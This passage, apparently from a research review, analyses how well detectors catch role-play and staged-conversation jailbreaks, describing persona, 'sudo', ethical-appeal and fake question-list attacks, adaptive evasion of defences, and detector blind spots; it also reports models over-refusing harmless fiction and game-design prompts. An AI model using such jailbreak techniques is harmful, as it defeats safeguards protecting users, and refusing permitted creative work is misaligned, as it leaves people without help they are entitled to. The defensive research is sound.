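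None of the studies separates staged conversations from other prompts, although their data almost certainly contains some. Some staged conversations are harmless, such as a prompt Farzam and colleagues built that asks for a chapter of a workplace novel in which coworkers discuss how to get home safely after drinking. Their dataset doesn't vary the number of speakers.

A high overall score is weak evidence that a detector recognises staged conversations. If they made up 2% of the jailbreaks in a test set, a detector could miss all of them, catch 97% of the others and still have an overall detection rate of 95%.

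### Predicting whether a role-play prompt will work

Johnson's 2024 MIT thesis, *Generation, Detection, and Evaluation of Role-play based Jailbreak attacks*, covers only role-play prompts that tell a model to become a character who ignores its developer's rules. Johnson wanted to know whether a classifier could tell from the role-play alone, before the user added a harmful request, that it would get past a model's safeguards. Such a classifier would let a company block dangerous personas at the start of a chat while allowing harmless ones.

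*Detection, Creation, and Evaluation of Role-Play based Jailbreak Attacks*, a poster by Johnson and Kagal, describes a way to generate training data for a classifier. They had only about 75 known jailbreak prompts, too few for training, so they had a language model write more from a handful of examples. They tried each new prompt with 15 to 20 harmful requests and labelled it successful if at least one reply was a jailbreak. They then added the successful prompts to the pool of examples for the next round.

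There were thousands of replies to check, so Johnson also compared ways of labelling them automatically. The best method turned each reply into an embedding, reduced it to two numbers and drew a boundary between jailbreaks and other replies. It was right 98% of the time. Searching for stock refusal phrases was right 70% of the time but found only 2% of the jailbreaks. Labelling every reply a refusal would have been about as accurate as the phrase search, since the published figures imply that only about a quarter were jailbreaks.

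The 98% applies to replies a model has already written. Predicting from the role-play prompt whether a jailbreak would succeed was much harder, and most of the classifiers couldn't do it. Johnson and Kagal tried six, ranging from logistic regression and random forests to a fine-tuned language model. They then measured how closely the new prompts resembled the known jailbreaks, and found an average cosine similarity of 0.77 for both the successful and unsuccessful prompts.

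This may be partly because every new prompt imitated ones that had already worked, so the failures were bound to look much like the successes. A dataset with more varied failures, such as badly written personas, would probably be easier to classify but less useful, because the difficult cases are the ones that look alike.

The labels also depended partly on luck. Suppose a weak prompt works with 5% of harmful requests, and each request is an independent attempt. With 15 requests, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. With 20, it is about 64%. Two equally weak prompts could easily get opposite labels, and no classifier could predict that difference from the text. A prompt that worked once would also get the same label as one that worked every time.

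Recognising role-play is easier than predicting whether an attack will succeed, because the evidence is in the prompt. A prompt that tells the model to speak as a pirate is role-play whichever model receives it and whatever the user asks next. Success also depends on the request, the model and sometimes chance. In Johnson and Kagal's tests, GPT-4 rejected 78.1% of the role-play attacks, GPT-3.5 Turbo 39.7% and Google's Gemini Pro 8.2%, so many prompts must have worked on one model and failed on another. A model update can also change whether a prompt works, as OpenAI's November 2023 update to GPT-3.5 did for most of the forum jailbreaks.

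A probe reads the target model's own hidden states, which gives it some of the information that Johnson's classifiers lacked. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) used probes to predict whether a jailbreak would work after the harmful request had been added. They applied 35 jailbreak methods to 300 harmful requests, ran more than 10,000 of the resulting prompts on five open models and recorded which ones worked. The probes used the hidden state of the prompt's last token, averaged over all of a model's layers. They were trained on equal numbers of successes and failures, so guessing would be right half the time.

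The probes predicted success with more than 80% accuracy on three of the models and at least 70% on the other two. This is better than chance, but it doesn't show that a probe could solve Johnson's problem. The probes had the complete prompt, and the 35 methods included very different techniques, such as replacing letters with numbers. A probe could do fairly well by recognising the method and learning how often it worked on that model, whereas Johnson's prompts all used the same basic method. When Kirch and colleagues tested the probes on a method missing from the training data, average accuracy was typically below 70%.

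## Tests on prompts unlike the training data

Most trained detectors do well when their test prompts come from the same collections as their training prompts. A company running a chatbot also needs to know how well a detector recognises jailbreaks that look different. Researchers can withhold one type of jailbreak from training, such as role-play, and then test the detector on that type alone. They can also withhold a whole dataset, so that the source, format and writing style of the test prompts are new to the detector. Or they can keep rewriting prompts until the detector misses them.

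Tests that withhold a type of prompt or a dataset from training use fixed prompts, whose writers weren't trying to fool the detector being tested. Attackers who adapt to a detector lower its detection rate further. Nasr and colleagues got past twelve recent defences this way in 2025.

### Withholding role-play from training

*Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues, 2025) tested a detector by withholding one type of jailbreak at a time from its training data. The detector was a fine-tuned version of BERT, a small language model designed to analyse text rather than write it. The data combined Shen and colleagues' forum collection with 78 jailbreaks from another source.

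The researchers began with a labelled sample that included 112 examples of character role-play and at most 38 of any other type. They trained classifiers on this sample and used them to label the remaining jailbreaks. For each of the five types with enough examples, they removed all prompts of that type from the training data, trained the detector on the rest and tested it on the removed type.

| Withheld type | Detection rate | AUC |
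|---|---|---|
| Character role-play | 96% | 0.99 |
| Acting as a superior model | 100% | 1.00 |
| Claiming unrestricted "sudo" access | 100% | 1.00 |
| Simulating a jailbroken model | 96% | 0.99 |
| Ethical appeal | 92% | 0.99 |

When the researchers split the prompts at random, so that every type could appear in training, BERT detected 98.3% of jailbreaks on average. Withholding character role-play from training therefore seems to have lowered that rate by only about two percentage points.

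The result probably overstates how well the detector handles unfamiliar prompts, because other types of jailbreak use personas too. A prompt that tells a chatbot to act as a superior AI, or as one that has already been jailbroken, is also role-play under the definition used here. BERT had therefore trained on many imaginary AIs before it was tested on the withheld characters. Hawkins and colleagues make a similar point about the three types in the middle of the table, which all belong to a group they call "privilege escalation". Withholding one of them still left the other two in the training data.

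The withheld prompts also came from the same sources as the rest. About 95% of the jailbreaks were from the forum collection, where many prompts are variations on a few popular personas. The classifiers that assigned the types were more than 80% accurate, so they could still have mislabelled a fair number of prompts, and one prompt could belong to several types. Some prompts very similar to the withheld ones may well have stayed in the training data under another label.

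Hawkins and colleagues extracted the most common keywords and found that jailbreaks often mention OpenAI, ethics and guidelines, apparently because their writers were arguing with the company's policy. A detector that learned those words could catch a persona held out of its training data without recognising role-play. It would have fewer cues in a scene between two smugglers who never mention a chatbot or its rules.

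Ethical appeals, which try to persuade the model that breaking its rules is the moral choice, had the lowest detection rate. The researchers call these appeals the most distinctive strategy in their data and conclude that detection gets worse as a jailbreak becomes less like the others. They didn't test the "contrastive" type, which asks for several responses to compare. This type is probably their closest match to the two-speaker prompts that Shen and colleagues called "Opposite".

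### Withholding whole datasets

Fomin (2026) set a harder test in *When Benchmarks Lie*, using about 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets. Of these prompts, 47% are malicious. The malicious prompts include jailbreaks, plain harmful requests, attempts to extract hidden information such as a password, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in an email, web page or other material that a model processes.

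Fomin's detector was a logistic regression probe trained to classify prompts as malicious or harmless. Its input was the hidden state from the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B at the token that ends the user's message.

Fomin first tested the probe by cross-validation, the usual method. It splits the prompts at random into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats until each part has served as the test, so every dataset contributes prompts to both training and testing.

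The stricter method, called leave-one-dataset-out, works like this:

1. Remove one dataset, such as WildJailbreak, from the training data.
2. Train a new probe on all the other datasets.
3. Use that probe to score the prompts in the missing dataset.
4. Repeat for each dataset, then calculate one AUC from all the scores.

Fomin merged two datasets that used the same password game, which left 17 rounds of training and testing. The probe's AUC fell from 0.996 in cross-validation to 0.912 in these rounds. The chance of a random malicious prompt scoring below a random harmless one therefore rose from about 4 in 1,000 to 88 in 1,000.

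The same thing happened with probes on three other models.

| Model | AUC in cross-validation | AUC on withheld datasets | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

All four probes scored almost perfectly in cross-validation, so those scores could not be used to predict that the two Qwen probes would do much worse on unfamiliar data.

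Some of the fall may come from how Fomin combined the scores. Each withheld dataset had its own probe, and a score of 0.3 from one probe may not be equivalent to 0.3 from another. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 for some datasets to 0.73 for another. Combining such scores can lower the overall AUC even if each probe ranks the prompts within its own dataset fairly well.

Accuracy also fell within single datasets, where this problem doesn't arise. Six datasets came with official test sets, so Fomin could compare a probe trained on other prompts from the same dataset with one trained on none of that dataset's prompts. Accuracy was between 1.2 and 25.4 percentage points lower for the second probe. The largest drop, from 94.5% to 69.1%, was on a dataset split evenly between harmless prompts and attacks, including jailbreaks, so guessing would be right half the time.

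### Learning the format instead of the attack

A probe can do well in cross-validation by learning which dataset a prompt came from. Of the 17 datasets, six contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. A probe that recognises the format of one of these eleven can label its prompts correctly without detecting any sign of an attack.

One of the harmless datasets consists of emails from Enron, an American energy company. The probe wrongly flagged 0.8% of these emails when others from the same dataset were in its training data, and 17.4% when Fomin withheld the whole dataset. Most of the emails left in the training data came from datasets of prompt injections, so the probe may have learned to treat an email as a sign of an attack. Fictional scenes could cause the same mistake if nearly all the scenes in a training set are jailbreaks.

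To check how easily a probe could recognise a dataset, Fomin trained another classifier on the same hidden states to predict which dataset each prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing.

Fomin then looked for the particular features that depended on one dataset. This analysis used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites a hidden state as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Ideally, each number, or feature, corresponds to one recognisable idea, such as an instruction to play a robot. The probe gives each feature a weight, and Fomin calculated how much of that weight survives when a dataset is missing:

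r = the smallest value of w₍₋ᵢ₎ / w

Here w is the feature's weight after training on all the datasets, and w₍₋ᵢ₎ is its weight after training without dataset i. Suppose a feature has a weight of 2 with all the datasets, 1.8 without dataset A, and 0.06 without dataset B. Then r is 0.06 / 2 = 0.03, and the feature's usefulness depends almost entirely on dataset B.

Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if r was below 0.5. By that standard, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features were shortcuts in Llama and 22 of 50 in Gemma. The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. Lowering it to 0.3 would reduce the share in Llama from 28% to 14%, and raising it to 0.7 would increase the share to 56%.

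These 14 features don't explain the whole gap. When Fomin removed them from Llama's probe, the probe's average AUC on withheld datasets hardly changed, probably because other features carried similar information.

Fomin also tried to remove the information about datasets by erasing the 16 directions in the hidden states that best distinguished one dataset from another. Accuracy on withheld datasets fell by 1.75 points, while erasing random directions made almost no difference. The probe seems to use some of the same information to recognise a dataset and to recognise an attack. Of six other standard remedies, such as giving small datasets more influence in training, the best raised accuracy by only 0.7 points.

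The model that writes the test prompts can also leave a recognisable style in them. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a comparison of 33 detectors, used an uncensored Mistral model to write some of its harmful requests. A small Mistral model tested as a detector scored about 97%, well ahead of the others. Its detection rate fell to 94% after a different model paraphrased the machine-written requests, while no other detector's rate changed much.

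WildJailbreak reduces this risk because language models wrote both its jailbreaks and its harmless lookalikes, so a detector can't separate them just by recognising machine-written prose. But if the detector's other training data contains machine-written jailbreaks and human-written harmless prompts, it may still learn to associate machine-written style with jailbreaks and wrongly flag the lookalikes.

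### What 78.6% on WildJailbreak means

When Fomin withheld WildJailbreak from training, the Llama probe classified 78.6% of that dataset's prompts correctly. This is worse than flagging every prompt, which would have been right 90.5% of the time because the test used 2,000 jailbreaks and 210 harmless lookalikes.

Accuracy also doesn't show which kinds of mistakes the probe made. A score of 78.6% means about 1,737 correct answers out of 2,210. If the probe passed all 210 harmless lookalikes, it caught 1,527 of the 2,000 jailbreaks, or 76.4%. If it wrongly flagged every lookalike, it caught 1,737 jailbreaks, or 86.9%. The detection rate is higher in the second case, but the probe would be useless for telling a jailbreak from a harmless prompt in the same style.

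The result depended on which hidden state the probe used. Using the state at the last token before the model's answer, instead of at the end of the user's message, raised accuracy on WildJailbreak from 78.6% to 85.7%. The same change reduced accuracy on a dataset of malicious emails from 71.4% to 29.1%. A probe on the much larger Llama-3.3-70B reached 90.5% on WildJailbreak, which is no better than flagging every prompt. It may still have been much better at recognising the harmless lookalikes.

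Fomin also withheld a whole category of attack from training. For jailbreaks, this meant removing both WildJailbreak and a set of multilingual jailbreaks. Accuracy on the two was 70.8% when only the dataset under test was removed and 69.8% when both were. The small difference doesn't show that the probe could recognise jailbreaks without having trained on any, because several mixed datasets stayed in the training data and at least one includes jailbreaks and role-play. The test by Hawkins and colleagues has the same problem, since removing all examples with a given label doesn't remove all similar examples.

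For plain harmful requests, accuracy fell from 71.1% to 44.6% when both sets of such requests were missing from the training data. Whether a withheld type of prompt is harder to classify than a withheld dataset evidently depends on what else remains in that data.

### How existing detectors compare

Fomin also compared the probe with detectors that anyone can download. They were built for different jobs, which affects how to read their scores:

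- PromptGuard 2, from Meta, is a small classifier that looks for jailbreaks and prompt injections. It is meant to recognise attempts to manipulate a model, so it may pass a harmful request that someone asks plainly.
- LlamaGuard, also from Meta, looks for harmful content in conversations. Fomin used Llama Guard 3-8B, the version that Qiu and Li tested.
- The Llama judge is an ordinary Llama-3.1-8B model with an instruction to label each prompt safe or unsafe. It had no extra training for the task.

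The table shows how many malicious prompts in the jailbreak category each detector caught. The last column gives the probe's detection rate after Fomin adjusted its threshold so that its false positive rate matched the other detector's.

| Detector | Detection rate | False positive rate | Probe at the same false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2 | 48.5% | 0.4% | 20.4% |
| LlamaGuard | 28.9% | 3.0% | 55.6% |
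| Llama judge | 60.0% | 4.4% | 62.7% |
| Probe, default threshold | 71.2% | 6.8% | |
| Probe, stricter threshold | 59.5% | 3.7% | |

The probe has the highest detection rate at its default threshold, but also the most false positives. At PromptGuard 2's very low false positive rate, the probe catches less than half as many jailbreaks. When false positive rates are matched, it catches only slightly more than the Llama judge but still far more than LlamaGuard.

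LlamaGuard's low score partly reflects its purpose. It caught 97.4% of plain harmful requests, compared with PromptGuard 2's 36.7%. But the jailbreaks in WildJailbreak also contain harmful requests, so its purpose can't fully explain why it missed so many. Even if every jailbreak it caught came from WildJailbreak rather than the multilingual set, it would have caught fewer than half of the jailbreaks in WildJailbreak. The wrappers seem to make harm harder for LlamaGuard to detect, much as they make a chatbot less likely to refuse.

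The detectors weren't tested on equal terms. Fomin could keep a dataset out of the probe's training but couldn't do the same for PromptGuard 2 or LlamaGuard, which may have trained on some of the test prompts. On the other hand, the probe had trained on many datasets that used the same broad definition of "malicious" as the test. The false positive rates come from five sets of ordinary prompts and emails, so they don't show how often the detectors would flag harmless role-play.

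Fomin also tested two detectors built for prompt injection, one from ProtectAI and one from deepset. ProtectAI's detector caught 73.6% of the jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 4.2% of the harmless prompts. It did better on both measures than the probe, which caught 68.0% and wrongly flagged 6.5% in the same comparison. But ProtectAI's detector caught none of the plain harmful requests and only 8% of the injections hidden in other material. Deepset's detector caught 96.6% of the jailbreaks but wrongly flagged 82.4% of the harmless prompts.

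A judge's results depend on both the model and its instructions. Fomin tried four sets of instructions with the same Llama model, and its detection rate for hidden prompt injections ranged from 11% to 93%. With the set that produced the highest rate, the model also flagged 18.9% of harmless prompts.

A newer or larger judge doesn't necessarily catch more jailbreaks. Waibl and colleagues tested 19 detectors on four sets of jailbreaks, including WildJailbreak and the forum prompts of Shen and colleagues. Given a short instruction to classify each prompt as harmful or not, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% of the jailbreaks on average, while the newer GPT-5.4 caught 86.4%. The larger version of PromptGuard 2 caught about 52%, close to its result in Fomin's test. The harmless prompts in this comparison were much harder to classify, because many placed an innocent request inside a jailbreak wrapper.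 GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged 15.9% of them, GPT-5.4 12.5% and PromptGuard 2 about 31%.

### Tests on new prompts

Public jailbreaks may appear in a guard model's training data, so some researchers write new ones. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 written for the study. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the best overall accuracy, but its accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones.

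Young suggests that the guards may have been trained on the public prompts, which is plausible since more than a third of these came from the collection by Shen and colleagues. But the new prompts also differed from the public ones in that most presented a harmful request as research or corporate work, and none of the categories was role-play. A guard could do badly on them because they were new, because professional requests are harder to recognise, or both.

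The mix of harmful and harmless prompts also exaggerates the gap. The public set included hundreds of harmless prompts, which many guards handle easily, but only 10 of the 145 new prompts were harmless. A fairer test would compare detection rates on new and old jailbreaks that use the same type of wrapper.

The gap also varied between guards, and was only 6.5 points for IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B. Young treats a small gap as a sign of good generalisation, but a guard that does poorly on both sets would also have a small gap.

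### Results for personas and stories

*GuardrailAgent* reports separate results for two well-known personas, AIM and Developer Mode, and for the more varied jailbreaks in WildJailbreak. The paper compares its system with four existing defences and gives results for each attack for three of them. PromptGuard checked only the prompt, while Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's moderation service also checked the reply.

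| Detector | AIM | Developer Mode | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard (2024 version) | 100% | 100% | 43.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 49.0% | 64.8% | 54.0% |
| OpenAI moderation | 55.2% | 40.4% | 49.2% |

PromptGuard caught the two famous personas every time but missed more than half of the varied prompts in WildJailbreak. Both personas use fixed templates, so a detector could catch them just by learning their wording. The other two detectors look mainly for harmful content and did about as well on WildJailbreak as on the personas. PromptGuard would come out far ahead in a test of only famous personas, even though it caught the fewest WildJailbreak prompts.

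Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, used a broader category called narrative jailbreaks, which includes personas and stories within stories. They tested five specialised detectors and six general-purpose language models acting as judges. They plotted the results for narrative jailbreaks without printing the numbers, but readers can work out a range from the overall scores.

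The overall score for jailbreaks is a weighted average of three detection rates. N is the rate for narrative jailbreaks, S is for altered text such as codes or reversed letters, and G is for prompts that another model refined automatically:

overall rate = 0.699N + 0.192S + 0.110G

LLM Guard, an open-source detector, had an overall detection rate of 79.9%. If it caught every jailbreak of the other two kinds, they would contribute 30.2 points, leaving 49.7 from narrative jailbreaks. Narrative jailbreaks made up 69.9% of the total, so LLM Guard must have caught at least 71% of them (49.7 / 0.699). The same calculation gives at least 81% for GPT-4 and between 35% and 78% for Meta's Prompt Guard. These estimates assume that two column headings in the paper's main table are swapped, as its separate results for plain harmful requests strongly suggest.

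LLM Guard caught most narrative jailbreaks but only 0.2% of harmful requests asked plainly. Mariaccia and colleagues conclude that such detectors match familiar patterns instead of recognising harm. Their narrative prompts came from public templates, so LLM Guard's high detection rate on them doesn't show that it would recognise a newly written story.

### The closest test to a staged conversation

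None of these comparisons reports a detection rate for fictional scenes with several speakers or for simulated bots. Waibl and colleagues wrote thousands of new jailbreaks, but they grouped personas with screenplays, nested stories, appeals to authority and prompts that exploit human-like weaknesses. Even a separate result for that group couldn't show how well a detector recognised personas or dialogue in particular.

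Two of their other techniques are closer to a conversation mockup. Both place a harmful question among a series of invented questions and answers about harmless subjects, such as travel or tidying a drawer. One puts the harmful question at the end and the other puts it earlier. The message appears to show that someone has already answered several questions, but the resemblance is only partial because the text looks like a numbered list and doesn't necessarily claim that the chatbot wrote the earlier answers.

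Three of the five specialised detectors, including both versions of PromptGuard 2, caught fewer than 7% of these prompts. The list contains little of the usual jailbreak language, with no persona and no order to ignore the rules. LLM Guard caught 52% and Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, caught 92%. But those two also flagged 41% to 64% of the lists containing only harmless questions, so they seem to have reacted largely to the format.

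## The cost to legitimate fiction and role-play

Ordinary fiction has many of the features of a staged conversation. *Too Good to be Bad* drew its test characters from a dataset of 23,191 scenes, many of them from novels such as *Les Misérables*. The dataset has 54,591 character portrayals, an average of more than two per scene. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro classed 27.5% of the characters as self-serving and 2.6% as villains. A detector that flagged every scene with several speakers and a bad character would flag many of these scenes.

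People also use role-play and simulated conversations for work and companionship. A game designer needs dialogue for thieves and guards. A nurse might practise with a chatbot that plays an angry patient, and a bank might train its staff with a script of a fraudster's phone call. A companion app gives its chatbot a persona before the user types anything, so a persona on that app is not evidence of a jailbreak.

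### False alarms on harmless role-play

Of the 1,000 harmless test prompts in *GuardrailAgent*, 100 are everyday role-play prompts that give the model a role, such as museum curator, and then a task. GuardrailAgent wrongly flagged 1.6% of the whole set, PromptGuard 0.6% and OpenAI's moderation service 2.2%, while Llama Guard 4 flagged 0.1%. There are no separate figures for role-play, but GuardrailAgent's false positive rate there would be 16% if all 16 of its false alarms were on role-play prompts.

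Both false alarms printed in the paper were role-play prompts. One asked the model to act as a software engineer and suggest a debugging exercise for interns, and the other asked it to act as a travel guide and plan a one-day itinerary in Rome. GuardrailAgent had matched them to a "Coding Mentor" persona and a travel-planning template in its database of known jailbreaks. The parts of those two stored prompts that the paper prints also look harmless. They came from the forum collection of Shen and colleagues, who labelled most prompts by how and where people had posted them, so some ordinary prompts were probably labelled "jailbreak".

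Harmless prompts written to resemble jailbreaks cause many more false alarms. In *Reflect-Guard*, Lin, You and colleagues (2026) tried to make Llama Guard 3 better at detecting harmful requests inside role-play and fiction. They fine-tuned one version on 1,000 prompts with the correct verdicts, and trained another to write a short analysis of each prompt's framing and purpose before giving its verdict. The table shows results on 796 jailbreak-style prompts from WildGuardTest. The last column is an estimate from the published precision and detection rates, which imply that about 340 of these prompts were harmful and 456 harmless.

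| Version of Llama Guard 3 | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 51.3% | about 7% |
| Trained on verdicts | 84.5% | about 17% |
| Trained to write an analysis first | 92.1% | about 28% |

The version that caught the most harmful prompts also flagged more than a quarter of the harmless ones. Its false alarms included a story about a hacking competition and a prompt that asked an "editor" to review a controversial academic article. Lin and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to recognise the framing typical of jailbreaks, which would explain why it caught more harmful prompts and flagged more harmless ones. Only 227 of the 1,000 training prompts were harmless, so it had few examples of the same framing used innocently. It still missed some harmful prompts framed as fiction, including one in another test set about a novelist writing a thriller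 on money laundering.

Some of the apparent errors in tests like this come from the labels. *JavelinGuard* (2025) cites a WildGuardTest prompt, labelled a jailbreak, that asks the model to play a linguist and discuss translating a historical novel for a class assignment. The prompt also tells the model to override all previous requests, so the label fits its form but not its purpose. Zaratiana and colleagues found a test prompt marked harmful because it asked for the personal data of Frodo Baggins, a character in a fantasy novel. A detector that correctly allows such a prompt is scored as wrong.

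### What over-refusal tests measure

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) describes it as a side effect of stronger safety training. It can also follow from edits to a model's hidden states. Chowdhury and colleagues used such edits to restore refusal, and some models then refused many more harmless requests. Researchers still don't fully understand the cause. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) points out that models can reject harmless requests even when all their training labels were correct.

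Recent guard models do fairly well on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The guard in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) wrongly flagged 4.8% of them. A later design that doesn't write out its reasoning flagged 4.0%, according to *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026). But XSTest focuses on alarming words, such as a student's worry about "bombing" a test, so a guard could correctly allow nearly all of its prompts and still flag a play about burglars.

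*No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) comes closer to role-play because it gave models personas defined by social and demographic traits, then asked them to perform three harmless tasks. On average, the models refused 14.7% of requests to judge whether a text was offensive, 5.6% of requests to judge politeness, and 1.4% of requests to decide whether one sentence followed from another. On the first task, refusal rates for individual models ranged from 0% to 87.4%. The differences between tasks suggest that sensitive subject matter strongly affected refusals, whatever the persona.

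Professional writers and designers run into the same problem with newer models. *The GenAI4IDN Benchmark 3.0* (Koenitz, Barbara and Eladhari, 2026) tested AI tools for designing interactive stories, such as games in which the player's choices change the plot. Claude Fable 5 refused four of the prompts, which asked for a plot, a set of game rules and two puzzles, because its safety filter classed them as harmful cyber content. OpenAI's GPT Image 2 refused to draw a map for a story about escaping from a mental hospital. Claude Sonnet 5, used as a judge, twice refused to rate a puzzle that another model had written.

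Koenitz and colleagues got past some refusals by trying again, but for others they had to state in the prompt that the content was fictitious. They don't give an overall refusal rate. Jailbreakers also insist that their requests are fiction, so honest users who learn to add this statement to get past the filters make their prompts look more like jailbreaks.

### How many alarms would be right

Most alarms can be false even when the false positive rate is far below the 6.2% in the *CT0* example. Suppose again that 100 out of 100,000 prompts are jailbreaks. This rate is an assumption, since nobody has a reliable figure for ordinary traffic.

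In Fomin's tests, PromptGuard 2 caught 48.5% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 0.4% of harmless prompts. At those rates it would flag about 48 of the 100 jailbreaks and 400 of the 99,900 harmless prompts, so about 11% of its alarms would be correct. Fomin's own probe, at its stricter threshold, caught 59.5% of jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 3.7% of harmless prompts. It would flag about 60 jailbreaks and 3,700 harmless prompts, so 1.6% of its alarms would be correct. Switching from PromptGuard 2 to the probe would catch 11 more jailbreaks and add about 3,300 false alarms, or 300 for each extra jailbreak.

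The share of correct alarms depends on three numbers:

precision = πd / [πd + (1 − π)f]

Here π is the share of prompts that are jailbreaks, d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate. The table shows how much the result depends on π.

| Assumed rate of jailbreaks | PromptGuard 2 | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 55% | 14% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11% | 1.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.2% | 0.2% |

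Results for fiction could be worse than this, since the false positive rates come from ordinary prompts and emails.

The same formula shows that role-play alone is a poor sign of a jailbreak. About 80% of the jailbreaks collected by Yu and colleagues used role-play. If we again make an assumption, this time that 10% of harmless prompts also use it, a rule that flagged all role-play would catch 80 of the 100 jailbreaks along with 9,990 harmless prompts. Fewer than 1% of the flagged prompts would be jailbreaks.

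### Weaker villains

Safety training can harm fiction even without a refusal, because a model may still write the scene badly. *Too Good to be Bad* had models play 800 characters, 200 at each of four moral levels, and used language models to mark anything out of character. The average score fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 3.14 for good characters with flaws, 2.71 for egoists and 2.62 for villains. The largest drop was between flawed good characters and egoists.

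The drop is consistent but fairly small. The score starts at 5 and falls by at least half a point for each deduction the judge makes, and a single mistake can lead to up to five deductions. The gap between paragons and villains therefore equals about one extra deduction.

In one scene from the study, a manipulative queen wants to enter the tower of a suspicious king. GLM-4.6, a Chinese open model that scored highest on villains, wrote a tense exchange of veiled remarks. A version of Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with insults and physical threats. The Claude models ranked near the top for general chat but in the lower half for villains, which the paper attributes to their safety training. That is plausible, but the study compared models from different companies, not the same model before and after safety training, so other differences could be responsible.

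Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *The Rise of Darkness*. They trained Llama-3-8B on conversations with 95 fictional characters, 21 of them villains, and varied the share of villain conversations from 0% to 50% while keeping the total number the same. As the share rose, the model got better at matching characters' knowledge and style, but its safety scores fell. This is good evidence that training a model to play villains can weaken its safety, at least in a small model.

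Tang and colleagues then tried to improve both role-play quality and safety by training the model to write a target score for each before every reply. They wanted the model to stay in character most of the time but put safety first when a user's question fitted a villain's dangerous side, such as when someone asks the Joker about bombs.

Such matches were rare in the data, so they made more training examples. GPT-4 wrote a library of risky exchanges for each villain, and the researchers measured how closely each question resembled them. Call this similarity G, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average weight given to safety was

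μ = w₁ + (w₂ − w₁) × σ(k(G − 0.5))

where w₁ and w₂ are the lowest and highest weights, k controls how sharply the weight changes, and σ is the same S-shaped function used in logistic regression. If the weights run from 0 to 1 and k is 5, a question with G = 0.1 gets an average safety weight of 0.12, and one with G = 0.9 gets 0.88. The researchers generated 20 replies to each of 4,886 villain questions and trained the model further on those that passed a safety threshold.

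| Model | Training | Role-play | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.593 | 0.550 |
| Llama-3-8B | With target scores | 0.618 | 0.594 |
| Llama-3-8B | With target scores and risky examples | 0.633 | 0.649 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.673 | 0.645 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | With target scores | 0.711 | 0.680 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | With target scores and risky examples | 0.644 | 0.722 |

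The target scores improved both measures in both models. Adding the risky examples helped Llama further but left Mistral worse at role-play than ordinary fine-tuning had, so the trade-off remained.

The safety scores in this table come from multiple-choice questions about offensive language and unfair bias. They don't measure whether a villain gives away dangerous information, and a convincing villain may need to be offensive. Three graduate students also compared conversations with five villains and rated the new method safer and about as good at role-play. But in one of the paper's examples of success, the Joker says he won't hurt children, which a writer might see as out of character.

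### Characters that refuse in their own voice

A model can also decline a dangerous request without leaving the story. Liao, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Stay in Character, Stay Safe*, built a system that does this without retraining the model, so it also works with closed commercial models. It improves through repeated contests between two language models:

1. An attacker writes harmful questions that exploit a particular character's background and personality.
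2. A defender answers as the character, using stored safety rules, rules for that character and examples of good replies.
3. A judge checks that the answer is both safe and in character. Failing either test counts as a failure.
4. After a failure, the system revises its rules and tries to rewrite the answer, storing the new version if it passes. When the defender blocks an attack, the attacker changes its strategy.

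In one example, a user asks for an undetectable poison. Playing the musketeer D'Artagnan, the model calls poison a coward's weapon. Playing the horror villain Freddy Krueger, it mocks the user for wanting something so dull. Without the system, the same model breaks character and gives a standard refusal.

Liao and colleagues tested the system on ten characters with two commercial models. The last two columns show the percentage of harmful requests the models refused, as judged by GPT-4o.

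| Model | Role-play score | Plain harmful requests refused | Disguised harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 24.6 | 96.1% | 62.5% |
| Kimi-K2 with the system | 35.4 | 97.4% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.4 | 97.2% | 79.6% |
| GPT-5.2 with the system | 35.6 | 97.8% | 84.0% |

Role-play and refusal both improved, but the two disguises in the main results were ciphers and computer code. The researchers list the AIM persona as a third attack but leave it out of those results, so the last column doesn't show how well the system resists role-play jailbreaks. Tests against the system's own attacker give a better idea. After 1,000 rounds of practice on each side, the defender refused 76% of the attacker's harmful questions, compared with 62% for the model alone.

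The role-play gain depended heavily on the stored examples. Without them, Kimi-K2's score fell from 35.4 to 26.5. Some of the questions the system had practised on came with reference answers, which may explain some of the improvement.

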